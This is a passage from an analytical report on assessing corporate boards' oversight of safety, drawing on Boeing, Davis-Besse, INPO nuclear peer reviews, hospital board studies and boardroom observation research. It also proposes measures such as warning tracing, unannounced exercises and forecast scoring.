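It also changed how boards keep records. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised directors to document their oversight of safety in records they could later give to shareholders. The advice is sensible, but it makes minutes less useful to an assessor. If a court may treat minutes that don't mention safety as evidence of neglect, boards have a reason to record every discussion of it, however brief.

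### Boeing in 2026

On 5 January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people received minor injuries. The plug was missing four bolts, which workers at a Boeing factory had removed to repair some rivets. They then closed the plug without replacing the bolts, recording the work or arranging an inspection. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs.

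Shareholders sued again before the same judge, but this time the board's records were full. Her ruling, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), describes a board that discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors heard about suppliers' defective parts, debris left in aircraft, poor recordkeeping, inexperienced workers and employees' fear of retaliation.

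The shareholders argued that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings in these reports and had put production ahead of safety. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She found that managers had described their efforts to fix the problems, and that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the blowout. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) points out that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

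Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm that defended the directors, emphasise how much the court deferred to them. Because of that deference, the ruling is limited evidence about the quality of oversight. Directors can avoid liability even with an "inadequate or flawed effort", provided they made it in good faith. BP's directors, who had a safety committee and received annual reports, might well have passed the same test.

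The missing bolts also show how far removed a board can be from the factory floor, even when it receives good reports. US accident investigators called the mistakes symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues", and regulators alleged 97 instances of noncompliance in their audit of Boeing and its main supplier. The directors had received information about the broad problems. To judge whether the directors had overseen those problems well, an assessor would have to find out whether the fixes that managers described were working, which the court did not need to decide.

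### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, and experiments suggest that they cannot simply set this knowledge aside. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, and they rated that outcome as more predictable than the others did, even when what he had told them was false. They also thought they would have predicted it without being told.

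A related error, outcome bias, is judging the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate more harshly if the patient died than if the patient lived, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski ran an experiment that was closer to the situation of an inquiry. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that the city had not paid for it and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group thought the precaution worthwhile, but more than half of the second group found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made little difference.

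Some of the Pike River commission's conclusions are open to this objection. It called the warning signals of 2010 "obvious", but it had picked them out of a mass of records after the explosion. Its factual findings are much safer because they don't depend on hindsight. They include whether the safety committee met and the fact that Dow had not read the insurers' survey. Hindsight can still make these facts seem more important than they were.

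### The companies that had no disaster

A more awkward problem is that inquiries, like the reviews at the Post Office and Carillion, examine only companies where something went wrong. Perhaps most chairs of mining companies leave insurers' surveys to their managers, and most of their mines never have an explosion. If so, knowing that a chair did this would do little to help identify a dangerous mine.

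The Baker Panel examined four refineries besides Texas City and found significant problems with safety culture at all five, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. This suggests that its findings weren't merely a product of hindsight about the explosion. But it also means that a refinery could have these weaknesses without suffering a disaster on the scale of Texas City, at least in the period the panel studied.

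Researchers could make a better comparison with existing records. Hawcroft was surveying more than 150 mining and processing sites a year when it visited Pike River. An insurer could check which boards had seen old surveys and how many recommendations were still open a year later, then compare the sites' later records of fires, gas releases and near misses. These events might be common enough to compare, although explosions would be too rare.

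Until someone does this, the case for the inquiries' findings rests mainly on reasoning about how oversight works. Directors who receive no information about methane cannot act on it, whether or not the mine ever explodes. That is enough reason to call their oversight weak, but not to predict a disaster.

### Signs that recur

Several weaknesses appear in more than one of these cases, and an assessor with access to board papers could look for them before an accident:

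- **Figures that miss the main hazard.** The directors of BP and Pike River received injury rates but little that showed whether the defences against an explosion were working.
- **A missing or inactive committee.** Pike River's safety committee had stopped meeting, and Boeing's shareholders alleged that no committee was responsible for airplane safety before the crashes.
- **Checks without follow-up.** Dow did not ask for Stewart's reports. At BP's refineries, auditors found the same problems repeatedly because managers had not fixed the causes.
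- **Reliance on managers to volunteer bad news.** Dow expected them to do so, and Boeing's shareholders alleged that its board had no regular procedure for obtaining safety reports.
- **Little knowledge of the hazard.** BP had no director with a background in process safety, and Pike River apparently had none who had worked in underground coal mining.

Boeing's board had dealt with most of these points on paper by 2024, so their absence does not guarantee safety. The third is probably the most informative, because a board can create a committee or recruit an engineer in a few months, but it can show that it follows up warnings only if it has already done so. An assessor could choose three critical reports from the previous two years, ask the directors what each had found, and then visit the site to check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

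## What researchers have seen inside boardrooms

Investigators who examine a board after a disaster can compare its conduct with official guidance, but they seldom know how ordinary boards behave. A few researchers have tried to find out by studying boards during their routine work.

Boards have good reasons to keep researchers out. Directors discuss unpublished results, possible takeovers and whether to dismiss the chief executive, and a shareholder's lawyer might later obtain an observer's notes. Most academics therefore work from published facts, such as the number of independent directors, and look for a link with company performance. Reviews of that research have found little if any evidence of a consistent link, according to *An Observational Analysis of the Impact of Board Dynamics and Directors' Participation* (Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer, 2014).

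To learn what happens in board meetings, researchers need an owner who will hand over minutes, directors who agree to be interviewed or filmed, or a regulator that makes companies publish how directors voted.

### The minutes of eleven Israeli companies

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses the minutes of eleven companies for a year each between 2007 and 2009. The Israeli state wholly owned nine of the companies and held about half of the other two, and the authority that oversees its shareholdings helped the researchers obtain the minutes. The 4,758 pages cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and, unlike most minutes, record what each person said.

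Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items of business by hand. For each one she noted the topic and whether the board made a decision or only heard an update. She also noted whether directors had more than one option, asked for more information, changed the proposal or started something themselves, and whether they voted together and in line with the chief executive. She reviewed her coding at least twice, but nobody else coded the minutes, so a second reader might have coded them differently.

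| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The board wholly or partly rejected the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Directors did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| The board asked for further information or an update | 8% of items |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |
| The board rejected a proposal, asked for information or took an initiative | 63% of meetings |

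In the published version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) concluded that boards are "active monitors", which mostly supervise management but sometimes step in. They classed about two-thirds of the items as supervisory, but their definition includes approving the minutes of earlier meetings and choosing someone to chair the meeting, and leaves out appointing or firing an executive. The two-thirds figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of the boards' work was oversight.

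The low rate of rejection is also hard to interpret, because a vote may not reflect the discussion that came before it. At two of the companies, directors thought the chief executive's budget needed large cuts. One board insisted on a new budget. At the other, the chief executive said that such interference verged on a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget, which counts as agreement with management in the voting figures.

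A board that votes unanimously may still be overseeing management well. According to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, Leblanc and Gillies, who interviewed directors and observed boards for their 2005 book *Inside the Boardroom*, argue that directors should disagree when an issue first comes up but reach a consensus by the time they vote. If a board rejects very few proposals, it could be because it pushed management to improve them or because it would have approved anything.

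Boards are easier to tell apart by the information they request. Two large companies asked their directors to approve early retirement for many employees. One board approved almost at once, after the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it. The other received a detailed breakdown but still asked which employees would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them. It approved the plan only at the next meeting, after management had answered.

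The boards were most active on audit, contracts and staff matters. They rejected or altered 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits, but only 1% of those on business issues. One of the "major initiatives" in the data was a two-meeting review of which employees should get a company car. A chief executive who had to replace a major strategic partner chose the new one before telling the board, whose only decision was to approve the legal papers.

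Even detailed minutes leave out what happens between meetings. At one company the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. Many months later the directors agreed among themselves that the company needed a new chief executive. Some of them made this clear to the incumbent, who found another job. The company's public announcement was a routine thank-you. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach learned the details from short interviews with directors. An assessor could have spotted the problem much earlier by comparing each set of board papers with the previous one and asking why the figures had disappeared.

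These boards differed from those of most listed companies. Ministers appointed the directors, most of whom earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and the chief executive could not be a director. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected better-paid directors to be more active.

### Minutes written for a court

The study would be difficult to repeat in the United States, where lawyers advise boards to keep much less detailed records. Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Field Guide* tells companies that minutes are not a transcript, that litigants may read them, and that directors should generally avoid keeping their own notes.

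Minutes that are too thin are also risky. In *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (2024), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, explains that the state's courts have given more weight to thorough minutes written at the time, and have been more likely to dismiss complaints against boards that keep them. But according to Kennedys' *Board minutes under the microscope*, a plaintiff can use very detailed minutes to show that directors had doubts, or present a passing remark as a warning they ignored.

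A careful company secretary will therefore record that the directors deliberated, but not necessarily what worried them. Anyone who coded such minutes would find plenty of evidence of diligence and hardly any of conflict, regardless of what happened at the meeting. The minutes may also have gaps where non-executives spoke most freely. In a merger case described in Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes*, a Delaware court noticed what appeared to be closed sessions without separate minutes.

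Researchers have a larger sample in Italy, where an unusual stock exchange rule requires companies to publish the minutes when a board votes on a matter that could move the share price. Bonini and Lagasio (2022), in *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, used several years of these minutes to study participation and voting. Directors presumably know that investors will read them. The rule also leaves out routine business, so the published minutes would not show whether a ferry company's board had discussed its failing fire pumps.

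### Filming two boards

Video can capture behaviour that minutes leave out, such as a director's silence. In 2010 and 2011, Pugliese and colleagues filmed three meetings at each of two small Australian membership organisations, which they called Green and Red. Both had entirely non-executive boards, and both faced a change in government funding that threatened their survival. The researchers coded who was speaking at every moment during 48 agenda items, then calculated for each item how long each person spoke, how many turns each took and who said nothing.

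On both boards, one person spoke for just over half of the average item, and three people accounted for about 85% of the speaking time. An average of 34% of Green's directors said nothing during an item, compared with 15% of Red's. Green's chair took the most turns in 23 of 24 items, often to hurry the discussion along. Green's board met on weekday evenings for about two hours, while Red's met on Saturdays for six to eight.

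Directors also rated each meeting out of ten as soon as it ended. The average was 8.6 at Red, where more directors spoke, and 6.5 at Green. With only two boards, the researchers could not tell whether wider participation caused the higher ratings, since Red also had longer meetings, a less intrusive chair and more discussion of strategy.

The ratings are also weak evidence about oversight, because Pugliese and colleagues did not code what people said and measured effectiveness only by the directors' own opinions. The imaginary ferry company's directors could all join in a two-hour discussion of fuel costs and be satisfied with it, even if they had overseen management poorly. At Red, the chief executive spoke longest in 17 of the 24 items, so even this livelier board was getting much of its information from the person it was supposed to oversee.

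### Sixteen disagreements

A later study, *Too Unsafe to Monitor?* by Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues, did examine the content of discussions. The researchers filmed seven meetings at five Australian financial institutions and identified every disagreement between directors and the chief executive that lasted at least a minute. They found 16, which lasted more than eight minutes on average. For each one, they noted what the chair did and whether directors kept asking the chief executive for information.

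On three of the boards, the chair asked each director for an opinion and held back at first. Directors on these boards kept questioning the chief executive. On the fourth board the chair gave little guidance, and on the fifth the chair dominated. Directors on these two boards talked over one another, criticised colleagues or withdrew from the discussion. One of the two boards, whose chair was called "a bulldozer" by a director, argued about disappointing financial results for nearly 30 minutes without reaching a decision.

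This board's directors were arguing mostly with one another and learning little from the chief executive, yet an assessor who counted only challenges to management might have given the board a high score. Veltrop and colleagues also surveyed 310 non-executives on 64 Dutch boards, and the answers supported the pattern they had seen on film. The survey is much larger, but it again relies on directors' opinions.

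Video research still covers very few boards. Bezemer, Nicholson and Pugliese (2014) also filmed boards at two Australian companies for *Inside the boardroom*, and a 2018 study by the same team used nine meetings at three more, according to Bonini and Lagasio. These four studies cover at most twelve boards, and fewer if any board appears in more than one study.

### What the cameras may have missed

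Directors may behave better than usual when they are being filmed. At Green and Red, people joked about the cameras at first ("Is my makeup OK?") and then seemed to forget them. Nearly all the directors in both projects said that filming had made no difference, although one thought the chief executive was quieter than usual. But directors may not notice changes in their own behaviour, and the researchers had almost no unfilmed meetings for comparison. One board stopped the cameras while it discussed a sensitive legal matter. The two researchers who stayed in the room noticed no change, but their presence may also have affected how the directors behaved.

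Boards that let researchers in may also be unusual. Green and Red received feedback in return for taking part, and the five financial institutions had asked the researchers to review their boards. A chair with something to hide is unlikely to ask for a review. Still, two of those five boards worked badly on camera, so even boards that volunteer can have problems.

Video of a board meeting also leaves out anything the directors settled beforehand. Directors at Green and Red said they had limited contact outside meetings, but the researchers could not check this. A film of the Post Office board's July 2013 meeting would not have included the complaints that the non-executives made over breakfast about the general counsel.

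Researchers can learn about these conversations through interviews. In a 1989 book, Lorsch and MacIver described boardroom discussion as "a charade" in which directors did not discuss important issues openly. But interviewers depend on what directors remember and are willing to admit, and directors may exaggerate their own contribution. Directors are also cautious in private, and some who spoke to Veltrop and colleagues asked the researchers to put down their pens.

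### Dissent in China

Chinese listed companies have to disclose directors' dissent, so researchers can study it without attending board meetings. Bonini and Lagasio describe two such studies. Jiang and colleagues (2015) examined how directors voted and how dissent affected their careers. Ma and Khanna (2016) linked dissent to a breakdown in the usual reciprocity between board members.

A vote against management is a good reason to look closely at the company, though it is a late warning if Ma and Khanna are right that such votes come after relations have broken down. A unanimous vote is far less informative. Directors at the Israeli companies often argued before a vote, and in many cases the minority then voted with the majority.

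To apply this research, an assessor could find the last few directors who opposed management on something important and check whether they are still on the board. If they all left soon afterwards, their colleagues may have learned to keep quiet.

### Language models as coders

Schwartz-Ziv had to read thousands of pages more than once. A language model could apply the same coding rules to many more companies, but no published study appears to have done this with corporate board minutes. The closest work is on negotiations. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024) reports that Claude 2 skipped some sentences and corrected the grammar of others. Claude 3 Opus fixed both problems, though long transcripts still had to be split into sections of about 100 sentences. Models have improved greatly since then, so obtaining the minutes is now a bigger obstacle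 than reading them.

A company could avoid this problem by having a model apply an agreed coding scheme to its minutes and giving outsiders only the totals. Someone independent would have to check that the minutes were complete and compare a sample of the model's coding with a person's.

Transcription software could record meetings much more fully than ordinary minutes do, but boards have reasons to avoid it. Philip-Katyal (2026), in *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes*, warns that transcription may discourage directors from challenging management. Skadden (2026) advises that a company may be able to defend routinely deleting AI transcripts until it expects litigation, when it has to preserve them. Someone assessing the board a year later may therefore find only the official minutes.

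If AI drafts those minutes, it may follow management's papers too closely and leave out directors' questions, according to MinterEllison's *AICD and Governance Institute*. The minutes would then lack the requests for information that were revealing in the Israeli study.

### Human and AI boards

Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave the same business case to six groups of executives and one group of AI agents, each acting as a board (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*). Human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts, participation and the chair's performance (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*).

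The AI board did better than the human board on almost everything, but it was weaker on relationships and culture. The assessors thought that the humans had made little use of the board papers and had kept going over the options, while the AI agents cited figures, reconciled discrepancies and agreed on clear next steps.

The result suggests that AI could help directors who don't read their board papers properly. It is less informative about oversight, because all the boards worked from a prepared case and had no company to investigate. A real board also has to find what management has omitted. The assessors could not check the decisions against later outcomes, and may have been impressed by well-organised prose.

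*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) uses a stricter test. Its simulated boards, made up of language-model agents with different attitudes to AI, voted on a pool of 154 proposals whose soundness the researchers already knew. The boards saw the same proposals labelled as the work of a person and as the work of an AI. Researchers can then count how often a board approves a bad proposal and check whether the label influenced the vote, however sensible the discussion sounds. They cannot do this with real boards, because nobody knows for certain which of the proposals are sound.

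### Measures an assessor could borrow

The most useful measure is probably what happens after a director asks for information. At the Israeli companies, boards made such requests on between 1% and 21% of items. A high rate could mean that directors were curious or that the papers were poor, so the rate alone is hard to interpret. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach often could not tell whether directors received what they had asked for. An assessor with access to the company could check who answered each request from the past year, how long that took and whether the answer dealt with the question. Lists of actions arising from earlier meetings, which Green and Red both kept, could help.

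Answers during a meeting deserve the same attention. *Challenge in the boardroom* classifies both directors' questions and managers' responses in recorded meetings. If a ferry company director asked what "95% of planned maintenance complete" left out, the operations director might list the overdue jobs, promise a report or say that the rest was routine. Counting only the questions would miss the differences between these responses.

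Assessors learn more from a director's silence when they look at it by topic. The naval architect on the ferry company's board, for example, might speak often about the new ship and never about maintenance. An average across the whole meeting would hide this.

None of these studies tested whether boards that scored well on such measures later missed fewer problems. The Israeli authority may be able to help, because it oversees 34 companies and has already arranged access to minutes. Researchers could code old minutes without knowing what happened next, then compare the results with later losses, accidents and scandals. Thirty-four companies may be too few to give a clear answer, but several years of minutes from each would be a far larger sample than the video studies have. Directors would also find old minutes harder to game than a new scoring system, because they held those meetings before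 anyone was counting their questions.

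## Assessing oversight of disasters too rare to count

Researchers could compare old board minutes with later losses and scandals, because many companies have some within a few years. But meltdowns and major explosions are so rare that a board can oversee the danger badly for decades without one happening.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose, with invented rates, that a company has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year if its board's oversight is weak and a 1% chance if it is good. Good oversight then halves the risk, which is a large effect. To detect it from outcomes, a researcher would compare two groups of companies. The standard formula for the number of company-years needed in each group is:

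n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of "finding" a difference that doesn't exist to 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the invented rates:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The 26 utilities that ran America's nuclear plants in 2011 would need almost 180 years to supply enough company-years for both groups, and about 70 catastrophes would happen in that time. If both groups' catastrophe rates were ten times lower, each group would need about 23,500 company-years.

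One company's record says even less. After k years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favour of good oversight is:

(0.99 ÷ 0.98)ᵏ

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 1% under a good board and 2% under a bad one. Five years without a catastrophe are then about 1.05 times as likely under a good board, so a reader who gave the board a 50% chance of being good should move to 51%. It would take 108 such years for this ratio to reach 3. A catastrophe is stronger evidence, but it is still half as likely under a good board as under a bad one, so it would lower the reader's estimate only from 50% to 33%.

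Both formulas treat every year as independent. In practice, a company's risk this year resembles its risk last year, so a real comparison would need even more data.

Serious near misses are easier to study than disasters because they happen more often. If companies with weak oversight had a 40% chance of a near miss each year and companies with good oversight had a 20% chance, about 80 company-years of data from each group would be enough to detect the difference. But the near misses have to share causes with the disasters. The everyday injuries that BP counted at its refineries mostly had different causes.

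### Hospitals, where harm is common

Hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to compare hospitals' results directly. In a 2009 study, Jiang and colleagues surveyed the chief executives and presidents of 490 American hospitals about their boards. They compared the answers with 20 measures of treatment and a mortality score adjusted for patients' risk. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, reports the findings. Better performance means higher treatment scores and a lower mortality score.

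| Board practice | Treatment, with and without it | Mortality, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Has a specific item on quality in meetings | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| Links executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Hears about corrective action after harm to patients | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 |

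The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but those in the last row were not. This fits poorly with the idea that boards oversee better when bad news reaches them. One possible explanation is that a yes-or-no answer cannot show whether the reports were informative or whether directors used them.

The study also cannot show that the first three practices saved lives. Chief executives described their own boards, and a well-run hospital may both set up a quality committee and treat its patients well. Another study, *Implementation of hospital governing boards*, illustrates the problem. Patients reported better experiences at hospitals whose boards reviewed complaints, but also at hospitals whose boards developed new sources of revenue and decided which services to outsource.

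*Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a comparison of eight Australian public hospitals, describes the links found in earlier research as generally small but significant. In *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at 15 English healthcare organisations, conducting 65 interviews and observing 60 hours of board meetings. They analysed this material with a framework built from the earlier research, so their study is not an independent test of that research.

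### Peer evaluations in the nuclear industry

Nuclear operators cannot learn much from counting meltdowns, so they inspect one another. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011).

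At that time INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people, a mix of permanent inspectors and staff on loan from other utilities. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site and up to two more on the report. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and examined how the plant found and corrected its own problems. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

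INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Executives whose site had a 4 had to explain it then and there. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

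The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. It charged lower premiums for sites with top grades, and it required utilities to belong to INPO or show they had equivalent oversight. Utilities pay for INPO, much as companies pay for board reviews, but a utility that dislikes its grade cannot easily hire a more lenient reviewer. Its peers also want accurate grades, because an accident at one plant would damage the whole industry.

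INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where workers had been sleeping on the job. Its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from 1984, and their concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut the plant. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The evaluations described so far are of plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which runs peer reviews worldwide, examines corporate oversight separately. By 2018 its members had to have a corporate review every six years, covering subjects including governance, oversight and monitoring (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). WANO also has a guideline on independent oversight, in which staff check the plants and report to senior leaders, up to the board of directors.

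Outsiders see almost none of this. WANO sends its peer review reports only to the host utility and its own regional centres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. INPO shares lessons with other plants after removing the site's name, and tells the NRC about serious problems at specific plants. The main argument for secrecy, as with private board reviews, is that people speak more freely to colleagues than to the public. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing whether low grades come before trouble. Non-executive directors may also depend on the chief executive to tell them the grade. The spill commission suggested that, in an oil industry version, companies be required to report their scores to their boards.

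The commission thought INPO had helped the industry improve, and pointed out that emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer. But the NRC and the insurers were also inspecting the plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that INPO inspected some plants with too little scepticism, and has questioned its impartiality because the industry pays for it.

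### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the reactor, had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. A thin stainless steel liner was holding back the pressurised water, although it was not designed to do so.

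GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the audit office of the US Congress, called the corrosion hole in the Davis-Besse reactor the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected in a letter to a newspaper, NRC's *An Impending Disaster ... Not* (2004). He wrote that the hole was "an enormous failure" by the operator and the NRC, but that preliminary analysis indicated the liner was strong enough. Whichever view was right, nobody was hurt, so a researcher who counted disasters would record none for the years of corrosion.

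Several assessors had looked at the plant before then:

- **INPO** evaluated it in January 1993. The results became public because the advocacy group Public Citizen compared them with the NRC's assessments. According to NRC (1994), INPO made five findings but mentioned only strengths in its executive summary. The NRC concluded that its own assessment substantially agreed with INPO's. The corrosion probably began around 1996, so this evaluation could not have caught it, and INPO's later ones are confidential.
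- **The NRC** regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer", and GAO found that it therefore inspected the plant less. NRC inspectors at the site knew most of the facts that pointed to a leaking nozzle, but did not put them together.
- **The company's quality auditors** praised staff for "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning acid deposits off the lid in 2000. They had read the paperwork but had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the video.
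- **The company's nuclear review board**, a separate body from its board of directors, noted in 2001 that a leak was fouling the air coolers. Staff already knew this. An executive told regulators in NRC (2002) that such boards typically did not meet at the plant during shutdowns, when staff did the inspections that mattered most here.

Most of these details come from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The case shows that several layers of checking can add little if each relies on the previous one's account. It can't show how well INPO's grades work, because nobody outside knows what grade the plant had.

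### Tracing one warning

An assessor can test escalation without a disaster by choosing a known warning, finding the person who first raised it and establishing what each later person received. The NRC task force's evidence makes this possible for a warning from April 2000, almost two years before anyone found the hole.

| Stage | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|
| Engineer's checklist | An engineer noted heavy leakage and red-brown deposits, a sign of corrosion, and recommended a detailed inspection. Nobody completed the form. |
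| First report | Staff described about 15 gallons of deposits, up to 1.5 inches thick, and attached photographs. |
| Second report | Staff attributed deposits to leaking flanges and did not address possible corrosion. |
| Cleaning | Workers removed the cleaning equipment after one day. Some managers knew that deposits remained. |
| Quality audit | Auditors praised the cleaning. |
| NRC inspection, 2001 | Inspectors saw a one-line summary that mentioned "boric acid leakage" but not its colour or quantity. They did not follow it up. |

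The task force examined the regulator and the plant, not the directors of the parent company, FirstEnergy. Anyone assessing the directors would have to continue the trace into the board's papers for 2000 and ask who decided what to include in them.

Tracing whether a serious warning reached the board intact could be far more informative than a clean record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a warning reaches a good board intact 80% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. Finding one that arrived intact then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is as much evidence of a good board as about 68 years without a catastrophe at the rates used earlier. Nobody has measured the real percentages. The evidence that tracing matters for safety comes mainly from failures such as this one, and the hospital survey found no benefit from merely reporting corrective action to the board.

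A company could game the test by offering a warning it had handled well, so the assessor should draw warnings at random from the original log. The log may also be incomplete. At Davis-Besse, staff did not always record problems, because managers often made whoever reported a problem responsible for solving it. So the assessor should also ask staff about warnings they never wrote down.

### Comparing what staff and directors know

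A wider test is to ask staff and directors the same question. In March 2010, weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, reviewers working for the rig's owner, Transocean, surveyed the crew. The spill commission reports that 46% of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

An assessor could have asked each Transocean director to estimate that percentage before seeing the result. If the directors' average guess had been 10%, it would have been 36 points too low, and the assessor could have asked what they based their guesses on. The same survey called the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", so a director who read only the overall verdict might well have guessed low.

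The explosion that followed is only one case, so it is weak evidence that the 46% was a warning. The survey covered three other rigs, and without their figures we cannot tell whether Deepwater Horizon's was unusual. Managers could also manipulate the comparison by coaching staff or briefing directors the night before. An outsider should therefore collect the answers anonymously and choose some of the questions after the briefing papers have gone out.

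### Unannounced exercises

An exercise tests what people do, which they may not describe accurately in an interview. At the imaginary ferry company, the assessor could arrange for an engineer to report at nine on a Monday morning that both fire pumps on one ship have failed. One safety officer knows that the report is false and can stop the exercise. The assessor records when each manager passes the message on and in what words. Suppose the company requires that the chair hear of such a failure within 24 hours. If the chair learns on Thursday that "a pump needs attention", the company has failed the test because the message was late and did not say that both pumps had failed.

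The Davis-Besse records offer some evidence that exercises reveal real weaknesses, although this evidence concerns control rooms, not boardrooms. In January 1993 INPO saw poor teamwork and communication when crews responded to simulated events. That April, workers performed steps in the wrong order and accidentally sent about 13,500 gallons of reactor coolant to a storage tank. NRC inspectors found inadequate communication. But operators responded very well when a cooling pump stopped that same month, so a poor exercise did not mean that crews would handle every event badly.

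Managers who learn the date of an exercise can prepare for it, and those who suspect one is coming may report everything to their superiors for a few weeks. Irregular timing helps, but too many false reports could teach staff to doubt real ones.

### Checking decisions against earlier criteria

Hindsight is less of a problem if a company has written down in advance what it will do when a danger appears, because the assessor can compare its decisions with its own rule. Davis-Besse's procedure required staff to inspect and evaluate leaks of boric acid. Staff found deposits on the lid during the refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, but the plant restarted each time without the required evaluation. Anyone with the records could have identified all three failures in 2000 without knowing about the hole. To assess a board, the assessor would use rules that directors had approved, such as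 the conditions for stopping work.

The regulator had a similar weakness. In 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC prepared an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. GAO found that the NRC's decision process "lacked credibility" and that the agency had no specific guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down.

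Broken rules are plausible evidence of weak oversight, but acid leaks recurred across the industry, and other plants may have broken similar rules without a similar disaster. Comparing many plants' records would show how worrying a score of zero is.

The easiest way to game this test is to write vague criteria. A company can also change the criteria just before they would apply. In February 2002 Davis-Besse made a leak check optional after promising the NRC it would do it, then skipped the check at the start of the shutdown. An outsider should therefore keep a dated copy of the criteria. A board may have good reasons to depart from them, but it should record those reasons before deciding.

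### Scoring directors' forecasts

Directors who understand a danger should be able to predict the ordinary events connected with it. An assessor can ask them for probabilities and calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result:

B = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the director gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

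Davis-Besse's crews cleaned acid off the air coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. In June 1999, an assessor could have asked directors how likely it was that crews would have to do so again by the end of 2001. Crews did have to, and the NRC task force counted 11 more cleanings after May 1999. A director unaware of the problem who answered 10% would have scored 0.81, while one who knew about it and answered 90% would have scored 0.01 (lower is better). By asking 20 questions a quarter about the next few months, the assessor could soon see which directors knew what was happening at the plant.

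The link to safety is the weakest of the five, because a director can predict a problem accurately and do nothing about it. Directors cannot improve their expected score by giving a probability they don't believe, but they can choose easy questions if the assessor lets them. Managers could also brief them on the answers, which would be useful if the directors remembered them afterwards.

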